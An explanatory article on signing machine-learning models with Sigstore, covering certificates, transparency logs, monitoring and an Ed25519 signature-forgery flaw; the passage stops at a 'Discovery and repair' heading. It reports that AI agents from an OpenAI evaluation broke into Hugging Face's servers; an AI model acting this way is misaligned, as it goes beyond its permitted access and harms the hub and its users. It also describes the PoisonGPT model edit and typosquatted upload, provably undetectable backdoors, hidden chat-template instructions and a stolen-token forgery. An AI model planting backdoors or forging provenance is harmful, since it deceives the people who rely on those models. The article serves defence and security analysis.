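# Signing machine-learning models with Sigstore: integrity and provenance

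## What a signature on a model is meant to show

Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a machine-learning model's files so that recipients can check who vouched for them and whether they have changed since. Software publishers have signed their programs for decades, but signing models is a recent practice. Since 2023, Google's security team has urged model makers to use Sigstore, a set of tools and services that lets a person or an automated training job sign with an existing login, without having to protect a long-lived secret key.

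Large models cost so much to train that most users get them from someone else, often through several intermediaries. A tampered copy can look and behave almost exactly like the original. Signing is meant to let users tell the two apart without having to understand the model.

### A four-file model and the hands it passes through

A released model is a folder of files. Nearly all of its size comes from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model has billions of them. A configuration file gives the number and size of the layers, so that a program can rebuild the network around the weights. The tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces, the only input the network accepts. A template formats a conversation as one long string, in the layout used during training.

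The small files distributed with a model matter as much as the weights, because an attacker can add a line to the chat template and insert a hidden instruction into every conversation without touching the weights. In April 2025, Google described a more direct risk in some formats for storing weights. An attacker can exploit how a program saves a model to disk so that loading the file runs the attacker's code.

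Suppose a lab trains a language model with eight billion weights and publishes it on a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models. The published folder holds four files: `model.safetensors` with the weights (about 16 gigabytes, at 16 bits per weight), `config.json`, `tokenizer.json` and `chat_template.jinja`. A third party unconnected to the lab downloads the folder and quantizes the model, which means rewriting the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on smaller hardware. At four bits per weight, the weights take up about 4 gigabytes. The third party uploads this copy to the hub under its own account, and a company downloads it and serves it to customers.

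*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls the lab a producer, the hub a distributor and the company a consumer. The quantizer is both a consumer and a producer, as is anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular task). Real chains are often longer than the example. According to Google, a typical application involves at least three stages (training a base model, fine-tuning it and building it into a product), usually handled by different teams and sometimes by different companies, with a hub between one stage and the next.

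### Digests, signatures and certificates

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits whether the input is a two-kilobyte template or 16 gigabytes of weights. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing a single bit gives one that looks unrelated. There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest, but the function is secure as long as nobody can find two that do. With an ideal 256-bit function, finding any such pair takes about 2^128 attempts, and finding a second file that matches a given one takes about 2^256.

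Comparing digests can show that two files are identical, but not where either came from. On 20 February 2016, attackers broke into the website of Linux Mint, a popular version of the Linux operating system, through its WordPress software and pointed the download links to a copy containing botnet malware. Hundreds of people downloaded it, according to *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of such attacks. The project advised users to compare their files with digests on its own site. The blog post *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* explains that this gives no protection, because someone who can change the download link can also change the digest next to it.

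(The post also complains that the project used MD5, an old and broken hash function, and says that forging a matching file would not be difficult. That goes too far. The attacks on MD5 known in 2016 let someone craft two files with one digest, which is a good reason to abandon it, but not match a file that somebody else had already made.)

A digest is useful if it reaches the user by a route that the attacker does not control. A digital signature provides such a route. The signer generates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. Sign(*sk*, *m*) produces a signature *s* on a message *m*, and Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) accepts or rejects it. Someone who has the public key and any number of old signatures, but not the private key, cannot in practice produce a valid signature on a new message. To sign a folder, the lab in the example computes the digest of each of its four files, lists the digests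 in a manifest and signs the manifest. The company checks the signature, recomputes the digests from the files on its own disk and compares them with those in the manifest.

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, states that signatures can be used to detect changes to data and authenticate the signer. The recipient can also show a signature to a third party as evidence that the signer made it, so a lab cannot easily disown a model it has signed. This guarantee depends on the underlying mathematics remaining hard to break. NIST warns on its *Digital Signatures* page that quantum computers threaten the current schemes, and in August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two more that NIST expects to resist quantum attacks.

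Linux Mint had been signing its releases, but the download page did not mention it. The attackers controlled the website, but CNCF notes that they never had the developers' keys, so a user who checked the signature would have caught the swap. People who already ran the system and updated it through its package manager, which checks signatures automatically, were unaffected.

That user would still have needed the right public key, and a key copied from the hacked website is no more trustworthy than a digest copied from there. Certificates address this problem by stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain identity between two dates. Each certificate is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such identities. The user's software already holds the authority's public key and uses it to verify the certificate, then uses the lab's key from the certificate to verify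 the model. The user no longer has to know every lab's key, but must trust that the authority checked the lab's identity properly and that the lab kept its private key secret.

It is now possible to mark where somebody could tamper with the model in the example, and what the lab's signature does about it.

| Point in the chain | What an attacker could do there | Whether the lab's signature exposes it |
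|---|---|---|
| Training run | Poison the data or alter the training code | No. The lab signs whatever comes out |
| Lab's storage, before upload | Replace a file | Only if the lab signed before the replacement |
| Hub | Replace a file, or offer a fake under a similar name | Yes, if the downloader insists on the lab's identity |
| Quantizer | Alter the model during conversion | No. The converted weights have a new digest in any case |
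| Company's servers | Replace a file between download and loading | No. The company loads the quantizer's files, which the lab never signed |

The second row is why CoSAI wants producers to sign as early as they can, ideally as soon as training finishes, and to sign again on publication. For the last two rows, the quantizer must sign the model and the company must be willing to trust the quantizer.

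### What Google hoped to catch

In October 2023, Google's security team set out what signing should achieve. Users should be able to confirm that they have the exact model its trainer uploaded, even if someone breaks into the hub that hosts it. This check also discourages the hub's owner from swapping the model. A bad model should either fail verification or have a signature that can be traced to the person who signed it.

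The example in Google's post was PoisonGPT, a stunt from earlier that year by the French company Mithril Security. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they downloaded GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME adds a small, calculated correction to the weights so that the model completes one statement differently and leaves others as they were. They supplied the subject, "first man who landed on the moon", and the new answer, Yuri Gagarin. Then they uploaded the edited model to the hub Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

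On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a toxicity test would not be expected to detect a changed fact about the moon landing, and Huynh and Hardouin were advertising their own product for proving where models come from. Still, a tester who does not know which fact has changed has no particular reason to ask about it.

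The fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, but it did not disclose that the model had been rigged. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done. The trick involved no break-in. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under EleutherAI's name, so the trick depended on a user misreading or mistyping the name.

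A signature would have protected such a user only if the user's software required one from EleutherAI. If the software accepted any valid signature, Mithril Security could have signed the fake as EleuterAI and passed the check. The fake would also pass if the user had copied the misspelt name into the verification settings. The signature would then serve only Google's remaining goal, tracing the model to its signer. The trace ends at an account, which is adequate when the signer is a company with a public presence but much less so when it is someone who has just opened the account.

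The hub itself can also be compromised, a risk that was more hypothetical until July 2026, when AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation got into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved on through its infrastructure. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, did not examine how far the compromise went, so it cannot say whether the agents altered any hosted model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Users could check this for their own copies if the models were signed, but otherwise they have to take the company's word for it.

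### Why not inspect the model instead?

If inspecting a model could show whether it was sound, it would hardly matter who had handled it. Google considers inspection insufficient and compares it to disassembling a compiled program to look for malware. Inspecting a model may be even harder, because a compiled program consists of instructions that somebody designed and a specialist can follow one at a time, while individual weights have no such meaning.

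*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for some networks inspection cannot work even in principle. The input to these networks is a list *x* of whole numbers from a limited range. The first layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *A* that has far fewer rows than columns and is never changed by training. A dishonest trainer generates *A* together with a secret list of whole numbers *z*, chosen so that *Az* is almost zero. Since *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, adding *z* to any input barely changes the first layer's output. The theorem requires that later layers cannot turn a small difference into a large one, so the trainer can change any input substantially and still get almost the same final output. If the network is supposed to raise an alarm, the trainer could use this to get an input past it.

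Finding such a pair of inputs without *z* requires solving a problem that is intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions. The trainer's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with the ratio *n*/*m*. The backdoored and honest models are statistically close, to within about √(*m*/*n*) ignoring logarithmic factors, which bounds how well any test can tell them apart, even one with access to all the weights and unlimited computing time. Exhaustive search would find such pairs in both backdoored and honest models.

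The language model in the running example does not meet these conditions, having no frozen random first layer, so the theorem does not show that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor there. What it rules out is a general method of inspection that would clear any model whatever. There is an awkward detail for signed training records, too. The dishonest trainer uses the same data and the same weight updates as an honest one and departs from honest practice only in drawing the random numbers for the first layer. A record that lists the data and the code, and leaves the randomness out, would look perfectly in order. (Bogdanov and colleagues also see a benign use for their construction. A trainer who reveals *z* thereby proves having trained the model, and anyone can check the proof by running the model on two inputs.)

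One could also retrain the model from the published data and code and compare the weights. Huynh and Hardouin argue that this fails because randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get the same weights twice, and because few could afford to try. Since testing, inspection and retraining are all unreliable, the user has to rely on someone's claims about the model and on knowing who made them.

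### Claims, and whom to believe

CoSAI treats a signed statement about a model as a claim by an identity, and distinguishes three kinds. In an integrity claim, such as the lab's signed manifest, identity A states that model X has a given digest. In a provenance claim, A states that process P produced X from inputs I. The lab might name its training code and datasets, and the quantizer might name the lab's original model and the conversion program. SLSA, a specification for recording how an artifact was built, provides a format for such records. In the third kind of claim, A states that X has some other property, such as a certain benchmark score. The first two kinds are also common for ordinary software. CoSAI adds the third because the behaviour of a machine-learning system is so hard to determine. People other than the producer can also sign these claims, so an outside tester could publish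 a signed score for the lab's model without the lab's involvement.

CoSAI calls a signed claim an attestation and recommends handling attestations with what it calls the claimant model. The consumer first decides whether to trust the identity behind a claim, then checks the signature and, if it is valid, believes the claim. If the claim later proves false, the consumer trusts that identity less. No central body certifies models as good. The company in the example might accept the lab's manifest and benchmark scores from two testers it knows, but refuse any model trained on data it distrusts. It might also refuse files in Python's pickle format, whoever signed them, because they can run code when loaded.

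The arrangement relies on false claims being detected, and some are harder to detect than others. Anyone can recompute a digest in minutes. Checking a benchmark score takes longer, but a sceptic with the model and the test can rerun it. A false account of the training data could go undetected for years, for the same reasons that retraining doesn't work as a check. Verifiers therefore rely most on the claimant's reputation when they assess provenance claims, which describe the most about how a model was made.

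CoSAI oversells signing in places. It says that signatures completely eliminate the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this holds only for consumers who verify the signature and know which identity to expect. Even then, a hub could hand out an old version that the lab has withdrawn as faulty, and its signature would still be valid. The paper also says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence. A signature can help establish whose file failed, but it can't give producers that immunity.

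The main limit of signing is that a valid signature does not show that a model is safe, accurate or free of backdoors. CoSAI states that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT under its own name, and the signature would have verified. A lab that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the resulting weights in good faith, and every downstream signature check would pass. In its 2025 argument for signing, Google assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and has not been compromised.

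## Sigstore: signing without a long-lived key

A conventional code-signing certificate lasts for years. A lab that holds one must keep the matching private key secret for all that time, yet available to sign each new model. If training jobs sign automatically, the key has to be on a networked machine. Anyone who breaks into that machine can sign whatever they like, and users' software will accept it, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*.

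A long-lived key takes work to maintain even if nobody steals it. Before its certificate expires, the lab has to re-sign its older models under a new one. According to Sigstore, this usually involves a long transition during which everything carries two signatures. If someone does steal the key, the lab must revoke the certificate and inform every user who might still check a signature made with that key. The older tools were also hard to use. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which non-experts could not cope with version 5 of PGP, a widely known signing and encryption program, and still struggled with version 9.

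*Sigstore* (Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias, 2022) proposes a system of the same name for signing without a long-lived key. The signer proves who they are with an existing login, receives a certificate that lasts for minutes, signs, and discards the private key. Public logs record the certificate and the signature, so misuse leaves a trace. This is usually called keyless signing, although a key exists for a few minutes. By the time the paper appeared, Sigstore had recorded more than 2.2 million signatures, including those on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

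### One training job signs a model

Suppose the lab in the running example uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, to start its training run and sign the four files at the end. Sigstore's *Spec* for client programs and its *Threat Model* describe the signing steps.

1. The job asks GitHub for an OIDC token, a short-lived credential in which a login provider vouches for a user or an automated job (OIDC stands for OpenID Connect). The token names the lab's repository and the workflow file that is running. It should also name the service it is meant for, so that a token intended for some other service does not work here.
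2. The job generates a new key pair in memory.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, in a request that it signs with the new private key. This signature proves that the job possesses the private key, so nobody can obtain a certificate for a public key that belongs to someone else.
4. Fulcio checks the token and copies the identity from it into a certificate, along with the name of the login provider. It enters the certificate in a public certificate log, receives a signed receipt and sends the finished certificate to the job. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
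5. The job signs the manifest of the four files' digests.
6. It sends a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority, a service that returns a signed statement of the time. With the older version of Sigstore's log, the job may skip this.
7. It submits the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signing events. Rekor checks the signature, adds an entry and returns evidence that the log contains it.
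8. The job discards the private key. It saves the signature, the certificate and the log's evidence in a single file, the Sigstore bundle, and uploads this with the model.

A person who signs by hand goes through the same steps, except that a browser window opens for the login. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the private key never reaches the disk or Sigstore's services. The 16 gigabytes of weights also stay where they are, because the manifest contains only their digests.

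A thief who copies the key an hour later cannot use it unless a timestamp service helps backdate the signature. The token should be equally short-lived, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw found in 2026 that turned a single stolen token into permanent signing access. Instead of a signing key, the lab now has to guard the login account and the workflow, since whoever controls either can sign as the lab. Sigstore recommends a second login factor on every account used for signing, but Fulcio cannot enforce this because OIDC offers no way to check for one.

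### How the log proves that it contains an entry

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without leaving evidence. Rekor would be of little use without this protection, which an ordinary database does not offer. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) that a user who looks up a digest in a database has only moved their trust from the download to the database.

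The evidence comes from a Merkle tree, a structure in which a single digest at the top depends on every entry at the bottom. With eight entries, e0 to e7, the tree looks like this:

```
                       root
                /                \
           h0123                  h4567
          /     \                /     \
       h01       h23          h45       h67
      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
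     h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
```

The bottom row holds the digest of each entry, so h5 = H(e5), where H is the hash function. Hashing two neighbours together gives the digest above them, so h45 = H(h4, h5), then h4567 = H(h45, h67), and, at the top, root = H(h0123, h4567). Real logs put one marker byte in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. Rekor signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

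Say that the lab's signature is entry e5. To prove that the log contains it, Rekor supplies three digests: h4, h67 and h0123. This is the inclusion proof, and the verifier uses it as follows:

1. Compute h5 = H(e5) from the entry itself.
2. Compute h45 = H(h4, h5).
3. Compute h4567 = H(h45, h67).
4. Compute H(h0123, h4567) and compare it with the root in the checkpoint.

If the sixth entry in the tree under that root were different, no three digests would make the last comparison succeed unless someone had found two inputs with the same digest.

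The proof contains one digest for each level below the root. Doubling the number of entries, *n*, adds one level, so the length of the proof grows as log2(*n*). Eight entries need 3 digests, about a million need 20, and about four billion need 32. Each digest is 32 bytes, so a verifier can check one entry among four billion with a 1,024-byte proof, without downloading the rest of the log.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log under one root. A consistency proof connects an old root to a new one and shows that the log has only grown. Suppose somebody saved the root, H(h0123, h45), when the log had six entries. The log now has eight, and Rekor supplies h0123, h45 and h67. The checker computes H(h0123, h45) and compares it with the saved root, then computes H(h0123, H(h45, h67)) and compares it with the new root. Both calculations use the same h0123 and h45, which together cover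 the first six entries. If the operator had altered e2 in the meantime, h0123 would be different and one of the comparisons would fail. Consistency proofs also grow only with the logarithm of the log's size.

### Accepting a signature after its certificate has expired

When the company downloads the model, perhaps a year later, the certificate will have expired. A web browser would reject it, but a Sigstore verifier checks whether the certificate was valid at signing. It runs the usual certificate checks with the timestamp in place of the current time. If the certificate was valid from 14:00 to 14:10 and the timestamp is 14:03, the signature passes, whether it is checked that year or ten years later. If a thief used the key at 15:00, an accurate timestamp would show 15:00 and the signature would fail.

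The scheme therefore depends on a trustworthy timestamp. Rekor v1, the original version of the log, returns a timestamp with each entry, so a signer doesn't need a separate timestamping authority. But Sigstore acknowledges that this time comes from the service's internal clock, which outsiders cannot verify. Someone who took over the Rekor server could backdate a signature so that an expired certificate would be accepted.

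Rekor v2, which Sigstore's *Releases* dates to 10 October 2025, no longer issues timestamps. The signer has to get one from a separate authority, so anyone who wants to backdate a signature has to corrupt or deceive that authority. A cautious verifier can require timestamps from several authorities. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the company's AICR software project signs its releases through v2, and its tool will not sign if no timestamp authority is configured, because nobody could verify the result.

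Most of the other changes make the log cheaper to run. Rekor v2 publishes its contents as static files, called tiles, which anyone can copy in bulk, whereas v1 answers queries from a live database. The operators start a new log each year and freeze the old one. Signers wait a few seconds for a response because v2 adds entries in batches. Rekor v2 lacks v1's search index, which Sigstore promises in *Rekor v2 GA* to replace with a separate service.

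In that launch announcement, Sigstore also promised to move signers to v2 automatically after a couple of months. In 2026 it decided to keep v1 as the default for the foreseeable future. Rekor v2 requires changes to client programs, and the coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures will require more, so the project hopes to make users update only once. Projects that manage their own signing can already choose v2. Everyone else still uses v1 and relies on its unverifiable clock, unless they add a timestamp from an outside source.

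### What the verifier checks, and in what order

The company in the example now has a model, a bundle and a view about who ought to have signed. Its software goes through the following checks and stops at the first failure:

1. **Time.** Verify the timestamp on the signature and read the time from it.
2. **Certificate.** Confirm that it leads back to Fulcio's root certificate, that it was valid at that time, and that it carries the certificate log's receipt.
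3. **Identity.** Compare the signer's identity and the login provider in the certificate with the ones the company expects.
4. **Log entry.** Confirm that Rekor vouches for the entry, and that the entry has the same signature, certificate and artifact digest as the bundle and the model.
5. **Signature.** Verify the signature on the manifest with the public key from the certificate.

The software then checks the four files against the manifest.

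The user must specify both the identity provider and the signer's identity for the check to be useful. If the user names only GitHub as the provider, anyone with a GitHub account can sign a model that passes. If the user gives only an email address, the check accepts that address from any provider Fulcio recognises, including one that is careless about verifying who owns it. Sigstore's specification is lax on this point. It recommends checking the provider "at a minimum", with only an expectation that verifiers will in most cases check the signer's identity too. That minimum would be useless to someone downloading a model. The model-signing library is stricter, as the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* has the user supply both values.

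The company still has to learn the right identity, and the page it downloads the model from is a poor place to find it, as PoisonGPT's misspelt name showed. An identity is easier to handle than a public key, though, because people can read it, the lab can print it in its documentation, and it stays the same across releases while the keys change.

Comparing the log entry with the signature may look redundant, since both arrive in the same bundle. Cosign, Sigstore's main command-line tool, lost part of this comparison when its developers reorganised the code, and in the affected settings it accepted any Rekor entry at all. As Docker's *CVE-2026-22703* explains, an attacker with a stolen identity could have attached an unrelated entry to a malicious file, leaving the identity's owner unable to audit the signing. The developers had already fixed the same fault once before. They published the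 new fix in January 2026, in versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-whqx-f9j3-ch6m* (2026). (The model-signing library uses Sigstore's Python client, not Cosign.)

When every check passes, the company knows that somebody logged in as the lab's workflow and signed these files at that time. Sigstore does not guarantee that the person was entitled to the login or should have signed the model.

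### Where the verifier gets Sigstore's own keys

All of these checks rely on the public keys of Fulcio, Rekor, the certificate log and the timestamp authority. An attacker who could give the company false keys could forge everything else. Sigstore delivers the keys through The Update Framework (TUF), which is designed on the assumption that someone will eventually break into the server that distributes updates.

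TUF's top-level file, the root, lists the keys that may sign everything below it. Five keyholders from different companies and universities share control of Sigstore's root and keep their root keys offline. Changing the top-level keys requires signatures from three of the five. Torres-Arias, who co-wrote the original paper, was among the five who signed the first root in 2021.

TUF gives the remaining jobs to separate keys, as Nesbitt describes. One signs the list of files and their digests. In Sigstore, these files contain the services' keys and certificates. Another signs a record of which versions of the lists belong together. A third signs a short-lived statement that the lists are current, and only this key has to be online all the time. An attacker who steals it can sign a statement that old information is still current, but cannot introduce a false key for Fulcio. Presenting an outdated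 list also fails, because version numbers may only go up and the statements soon expire.

If someone compromises Fulcio, the keyholders can withdraw its key and publish the time of the compromise, so that older signatures remain valid. But the first copy of the root file normally comes with the client program, and a user who installs a doctored client cannot trust any of its checks. Sigstore's client specification does not cover secure delivery of this material.

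The threat model works through what an attacker gains from taking over each part of the system.

| Part taken over | What the attacker can do | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's account or workflow | Sign as the lab | The lab finds entries it did not make |
| Login provider | Sign as anyone who logs in there | The account holders find entries they did not make |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone, from any provider | The people impersonated find the certificates in the certificate log |
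| Rekor v1 | Backdate signatures, deny that genuine entries exist, show different logs to different people | Monitors compare saved roots with current ones |
| TUF root keys | Replace all of Sigstore's services | Monitors might notice, but Sigstore's administrators could not recover |

Nearly every entry in the last column requires somebody to be looking.

### Can the log show different people different things?

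In April 2025, Google recommended Sigstore as the default way to sign models, citing its public log as one reason. Google wrote that because anyone can audit the log, "split-view attacks are not possible" and every user gets exactly the same model.

A split view is possible with the tree described above. Rekor's operator, or a thief with Rekor's key, could keep two versions of the log, one where e5 is a signature in the lab's name on a tampered model and another where e5 is something harmless. The company receives the tampered model with an inclusion proof from the first version, while the lab, checking for misuse of its name, sees only the second. Both inclusion proofs are correct, and both roots carry Rekor's genuine signature. The attacker still needs a certificate in the lab's name to forge the signature, but the split hides the forgery from the lab, the only party that would recognise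 it. The lab might still find the certificate in the separate certificate log, but Sigstore operates that log too.

Only someone who sees both roots can expose a split. Two signed roots with different values for the same number of entries prove that the log has misbehaved. Monitors can find such a pair by exchanging the roots they have received. Sigstore's threat model assumes that several monitors do this, but it doesn't name any.

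The other remedy is independent witnesses. A witness remembers the last root it saw from a log, asks for a consistency proof whenever the log presents a new one, and countersigns only if the proof holds. Verifiers then reject any root without enough countersignatures. Suppose the company knows five witnesses and requires countersignatures from four. Two conflicting roots would need eight countersignatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does.

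In April 2025 none of this was part of Rekor. When Sigstore launched Rekor v2 that October, it said witnessing was coming "soon", and the release notes for 10 November list "Enable log witnessing". The Rekor v2 software therefore supports witnessing, but most people do not use that version.

The witnesses are still at an early stage. Google runs some for development and staging (a rehearsal for live service) and says its production witness is still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness has decent odds of meeting bugs. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* says the network operator provides others as a courtesy, including one for testing and one for staging. Sigstore's client specification suggests witnesses as a safeguard when a verifier queries the certificate log online, but its standard procedure for a Rekor entry does not include counting countersignatures.

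So Google's claim was too strong at the time, and it still is for signatures in the default log. The second half of the claim would be false even with perfect witnesses. A lab can sign two different models, both entries can be in the same consistent log, and a hub can give one model to some users and the other to the rest. Anyone who reads the log can find both signatures, but the log doesn't control which model a user receives.

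### Who is watching?

An insider who can start the lab's workflow gets a real certificate and can produce a signature that passes every check. Rekor logs the signing but does not prevent it. When Sigstore announced the model-signing library, it argued that monitoring the log would keep a rogue insider from releasing models under the company's name, but catching the insider depends on somebody at the lab noticing the entry and realising that it matches no planned release. Verifiers also have to require a log entry, because Sigstore's specification lets signers skip the log and verifiers accept signatures without an entry.

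Sigstore's operators leave log monitoring to the signers. Fulcio does not watch the certificate log for misuse, and the *Security model* warns that misbehaviour may go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes the tool Sigstore supplies for this. Rekor-monitor uses consistency proofs to check that the log has only grown since the last run, and it searches the new entries for any identity on a given list. When it finds one, it can open a GitHub issue or send an email. A publisher can schedule it to run every hour.

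The tool was unfinished for years. In 2025, Sigstore's maintainers and Trail of Bits asked the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for $96,000 to complete it. Their request, *Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, describes monitoring as the main advantage of a log over older ways of signing and concedes that a signature in an unaudited log "adds little value". The applicants knew of nobody who watched Fulcio's certificate log and matched its entries against Rekor's, although registries for Python and JavaScript packages already supported Sigstore signatures.

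Trail of Bits reported in December 2025 that it was getting the tool ready for production, with support for Rekor v2 and a ready-made GitHub job. A next step was a hosted service where a publisher could enter an identity and receive alerts.

AICR's developers wanted to know whether anyone else had signed under their release identity. Rekor v1 can't search by the identity in a certificate, and a keyless signer has no fixed public key to search for, so they would have had to read every entry in the log. NVIDIA measured such a scan at roughly 50 times slower than the log grows. Rekor v2 lets a reader fetch 256 entries at once, which made the scan about a hundred times faster and allowed a single process to keep up. This was the main reason AICR moved to v2. The measurement comes from one team's scanner in a job with limited running time, and somebody with more machines could presumably do better,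 but it suggests that most publishers who sign to the default log cannot realistically monitor it on their own.

Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* announces that Sigstore now also publishes a copy of Rekor that anyone can search in BigQuery, Google's database service. A lab could look up its own identity there at little cost, but it would have to trust that the copy is complete, and the Merkle tree was supposed to make that sort of trust unnecessary.

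There is little evidence on how many signers monitor transparency logs. Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners, 13 of them from organisations that use Sigstore. Eight used Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and three of those were still trying it out. One practitioner complained about the effort of monitoring. The study examined usability and did not count who monitors. The researchers found their first participants through the steering committee of a related security project, and people recruited that way probably know far more about transparency logs than the average model publisher does. Some of them were still only trying Rekor, so regular monitoring seems unlikely to be common among model publishers.

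### Names in a public log

Monitoring works because each entry contains a certificate that names the signer. The name is usually an email address for a person; for a training job it is the repository and workflow, which may reveal the name of an internal project. The entry also shows when the signing happened, so a lab that signs as soon as training ends may reveal a new model weeks before it means to announce it. The digest reveals nothing about the weights, but anyone who later obtains the files can match them to the entry. Nobody can delete an entry, and the searchable copy makes old ones easy to find.

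Several practitioners interviewed by Kalu and colleagues worried about exposing company information in this way. One liked the log but wanted to be "careful who it's transparent to". Sigstore's specification lets signers skip Rekor and rely on a timestamp authority instead. Users who do not require a log entry can still verify the signature. However, the lab then has no record in Rekor that would reveal somebody else signing in its name, and Fulcio's certificate log still shows the signer's identity.

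A company can also run its own Fulcio and Rekor. Red Hat sells a private version of Sigstore, Trusted Artifact Signer, and has added rekor-monitor to it. Private instances avoid the public service's limits on the number of signatures, which some of the interviewed companies had run into, but they are hard to run. Only two of the practitioners had one running, and others complained of thin documentation and infrastructure costs.

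A private log gives outsiders less assurance because the company that trained the model runs the log, chooses who may read it and distributes the keys for checking it. The company's security team can use the log to catch a rogue insider, but a customer cannot tell whether the company has shown everyone the same entries. That is acceptable for a model used only inside the company. A lab that plans to publish its model could sign privately when training ends and again through the public log at release. This follows CoSAI's advice to sign at both points and keeps the model out of public view until release.

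## When the signing identity fails: the Ed25519 flaw and reused names

Keyless signing is safe only if a certificate becomes useless after about ten minutes and the name in it keeps referring to the same signer. In 2026, researchers found flaws that broke both conditions. On 3 December, the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that let people keep signing with an expired certificate. The other flaw became public in October and affected npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It let strangers claim repository names that their owners had given up.

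### A public key that fits every message

Ed25519, one of the signature schemes that Sigstore accepts, works with the points on a fixed curve. Adding two points gives a third, and [*n*]*P* means *n* copies of the point *P* added together. Computing [*n*]*P* is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *n* from the result.

Everyone uses the same base point *B*. The signer has a secret number *a* and publishes the point *A* = [*a*]*B* as the public key. Signing a message *M* takes three steps:

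1. Derive a fresh secret number *r* and compute *R* = [*r*]*B*.
2. Compute *h* = H(*R*, *A*, *M*), where H is a hash function.
3. Compute *S* = *r* + *ha*, reduced modulo a fixed prime.

The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*), 64 bytes in all. The verifier recomputes *h* and checks that

[*S*]*B* = *R* + [*h*]*A*

A genuine signature passes because [*r* + *ha*]*B* equals [*r*]*B* plus *h* copies of [*a*]*B*. The message affects this equation only through *h*, and *h* appears only as the multiplier of *A*. If someone alters the message, *h* changes, so the right-hand side changes and the old *S* no longer satisfies the equation.

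The curve also has a neutral element, *O*, which behaves like zero in ordinary addition. Adding it to any point leaves that point unchanged, and any number of copies of *O* add up to *O*. If an attacker registers *O* as a public key, [*h*]*A* is *O* whatever the message was, and the check shrinks to

[*S*]*B* = *R*

The message no longer appears in the equation. The simplest solution is *S* = 0 and *R* = *O*, which gives a 64-byte signature whose bytes are all zero except for a single 1. This signature verifies for any message, including the lab's real manifest and the manifest of a tampered copy. The secret number behind this key is zero, so discarding the private key after use gives no protection.

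Other keys besides *O* are dangerous too. The curve has eight points of small order, which are points that give *O* when eight or fewer copies are added together. With a key of order eight, [*h*]*A* still equals *O* whenever *h* is a multiple of eight, which happens for about one message in eight. An attacker could keep changing a comment in one of the model's files until the fixed signature passed verification. A complete fix must reject all eight points.

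Normally, someone who picks such a key harms only themselves, which may be why many Ed25519 libraries accept it. *Double Public Key Signing Function Oracle Attack on EdDSA Software Implementations* (2023), however, describes an earlier case, a 2017 flaw in the cryptocurrency Monero's Ed25519 code that let users get around its protection against spending the same money twice. The fix was to check the order of the key.

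### From ten minutes to forever

Suppose a thief copies the OIDC token from the lab's training job at 14:00.

1. The thief sends the token to Fulcio with *O* as the public key. The fixed signature passes Fulcio's check for possession of the private key.
2. Fulcio issues a certificate in the lab's name, valid until 14:10.
3. The thief sends the fixed signature to a timestamp authority, which certifies that it existed at 14:03.
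4. Months later, the thief tampers with a model, writes a manifest for it and attaches the same certificate, signature and timestamp.

The verifier receives a genuine certificate, a genuine timestamp from within the certificate's ten-minute validity period, and a signature that matches the new manifest. The timestamp covers only the signature, which is normally enough because a signature matches only one message. Chainguard points out that neither the odd key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own.

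People other than the thief could also have impersonated the lab. No step after the third involves a secret, so anyone who obtained one forged bundle could have moved its signature and timestamp to a different model.

A timestamp from Rekor v1 is not easily reused in this way. The log entry contains the artifact's digest as well as the signature, so its time applies to one artifact. Verifiers that took the time from such an entry should have been safe. Rekor v2 relies on separate timestamp authorities, which issue the kind of timestamp that the attack needs.

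### Discovery and repair

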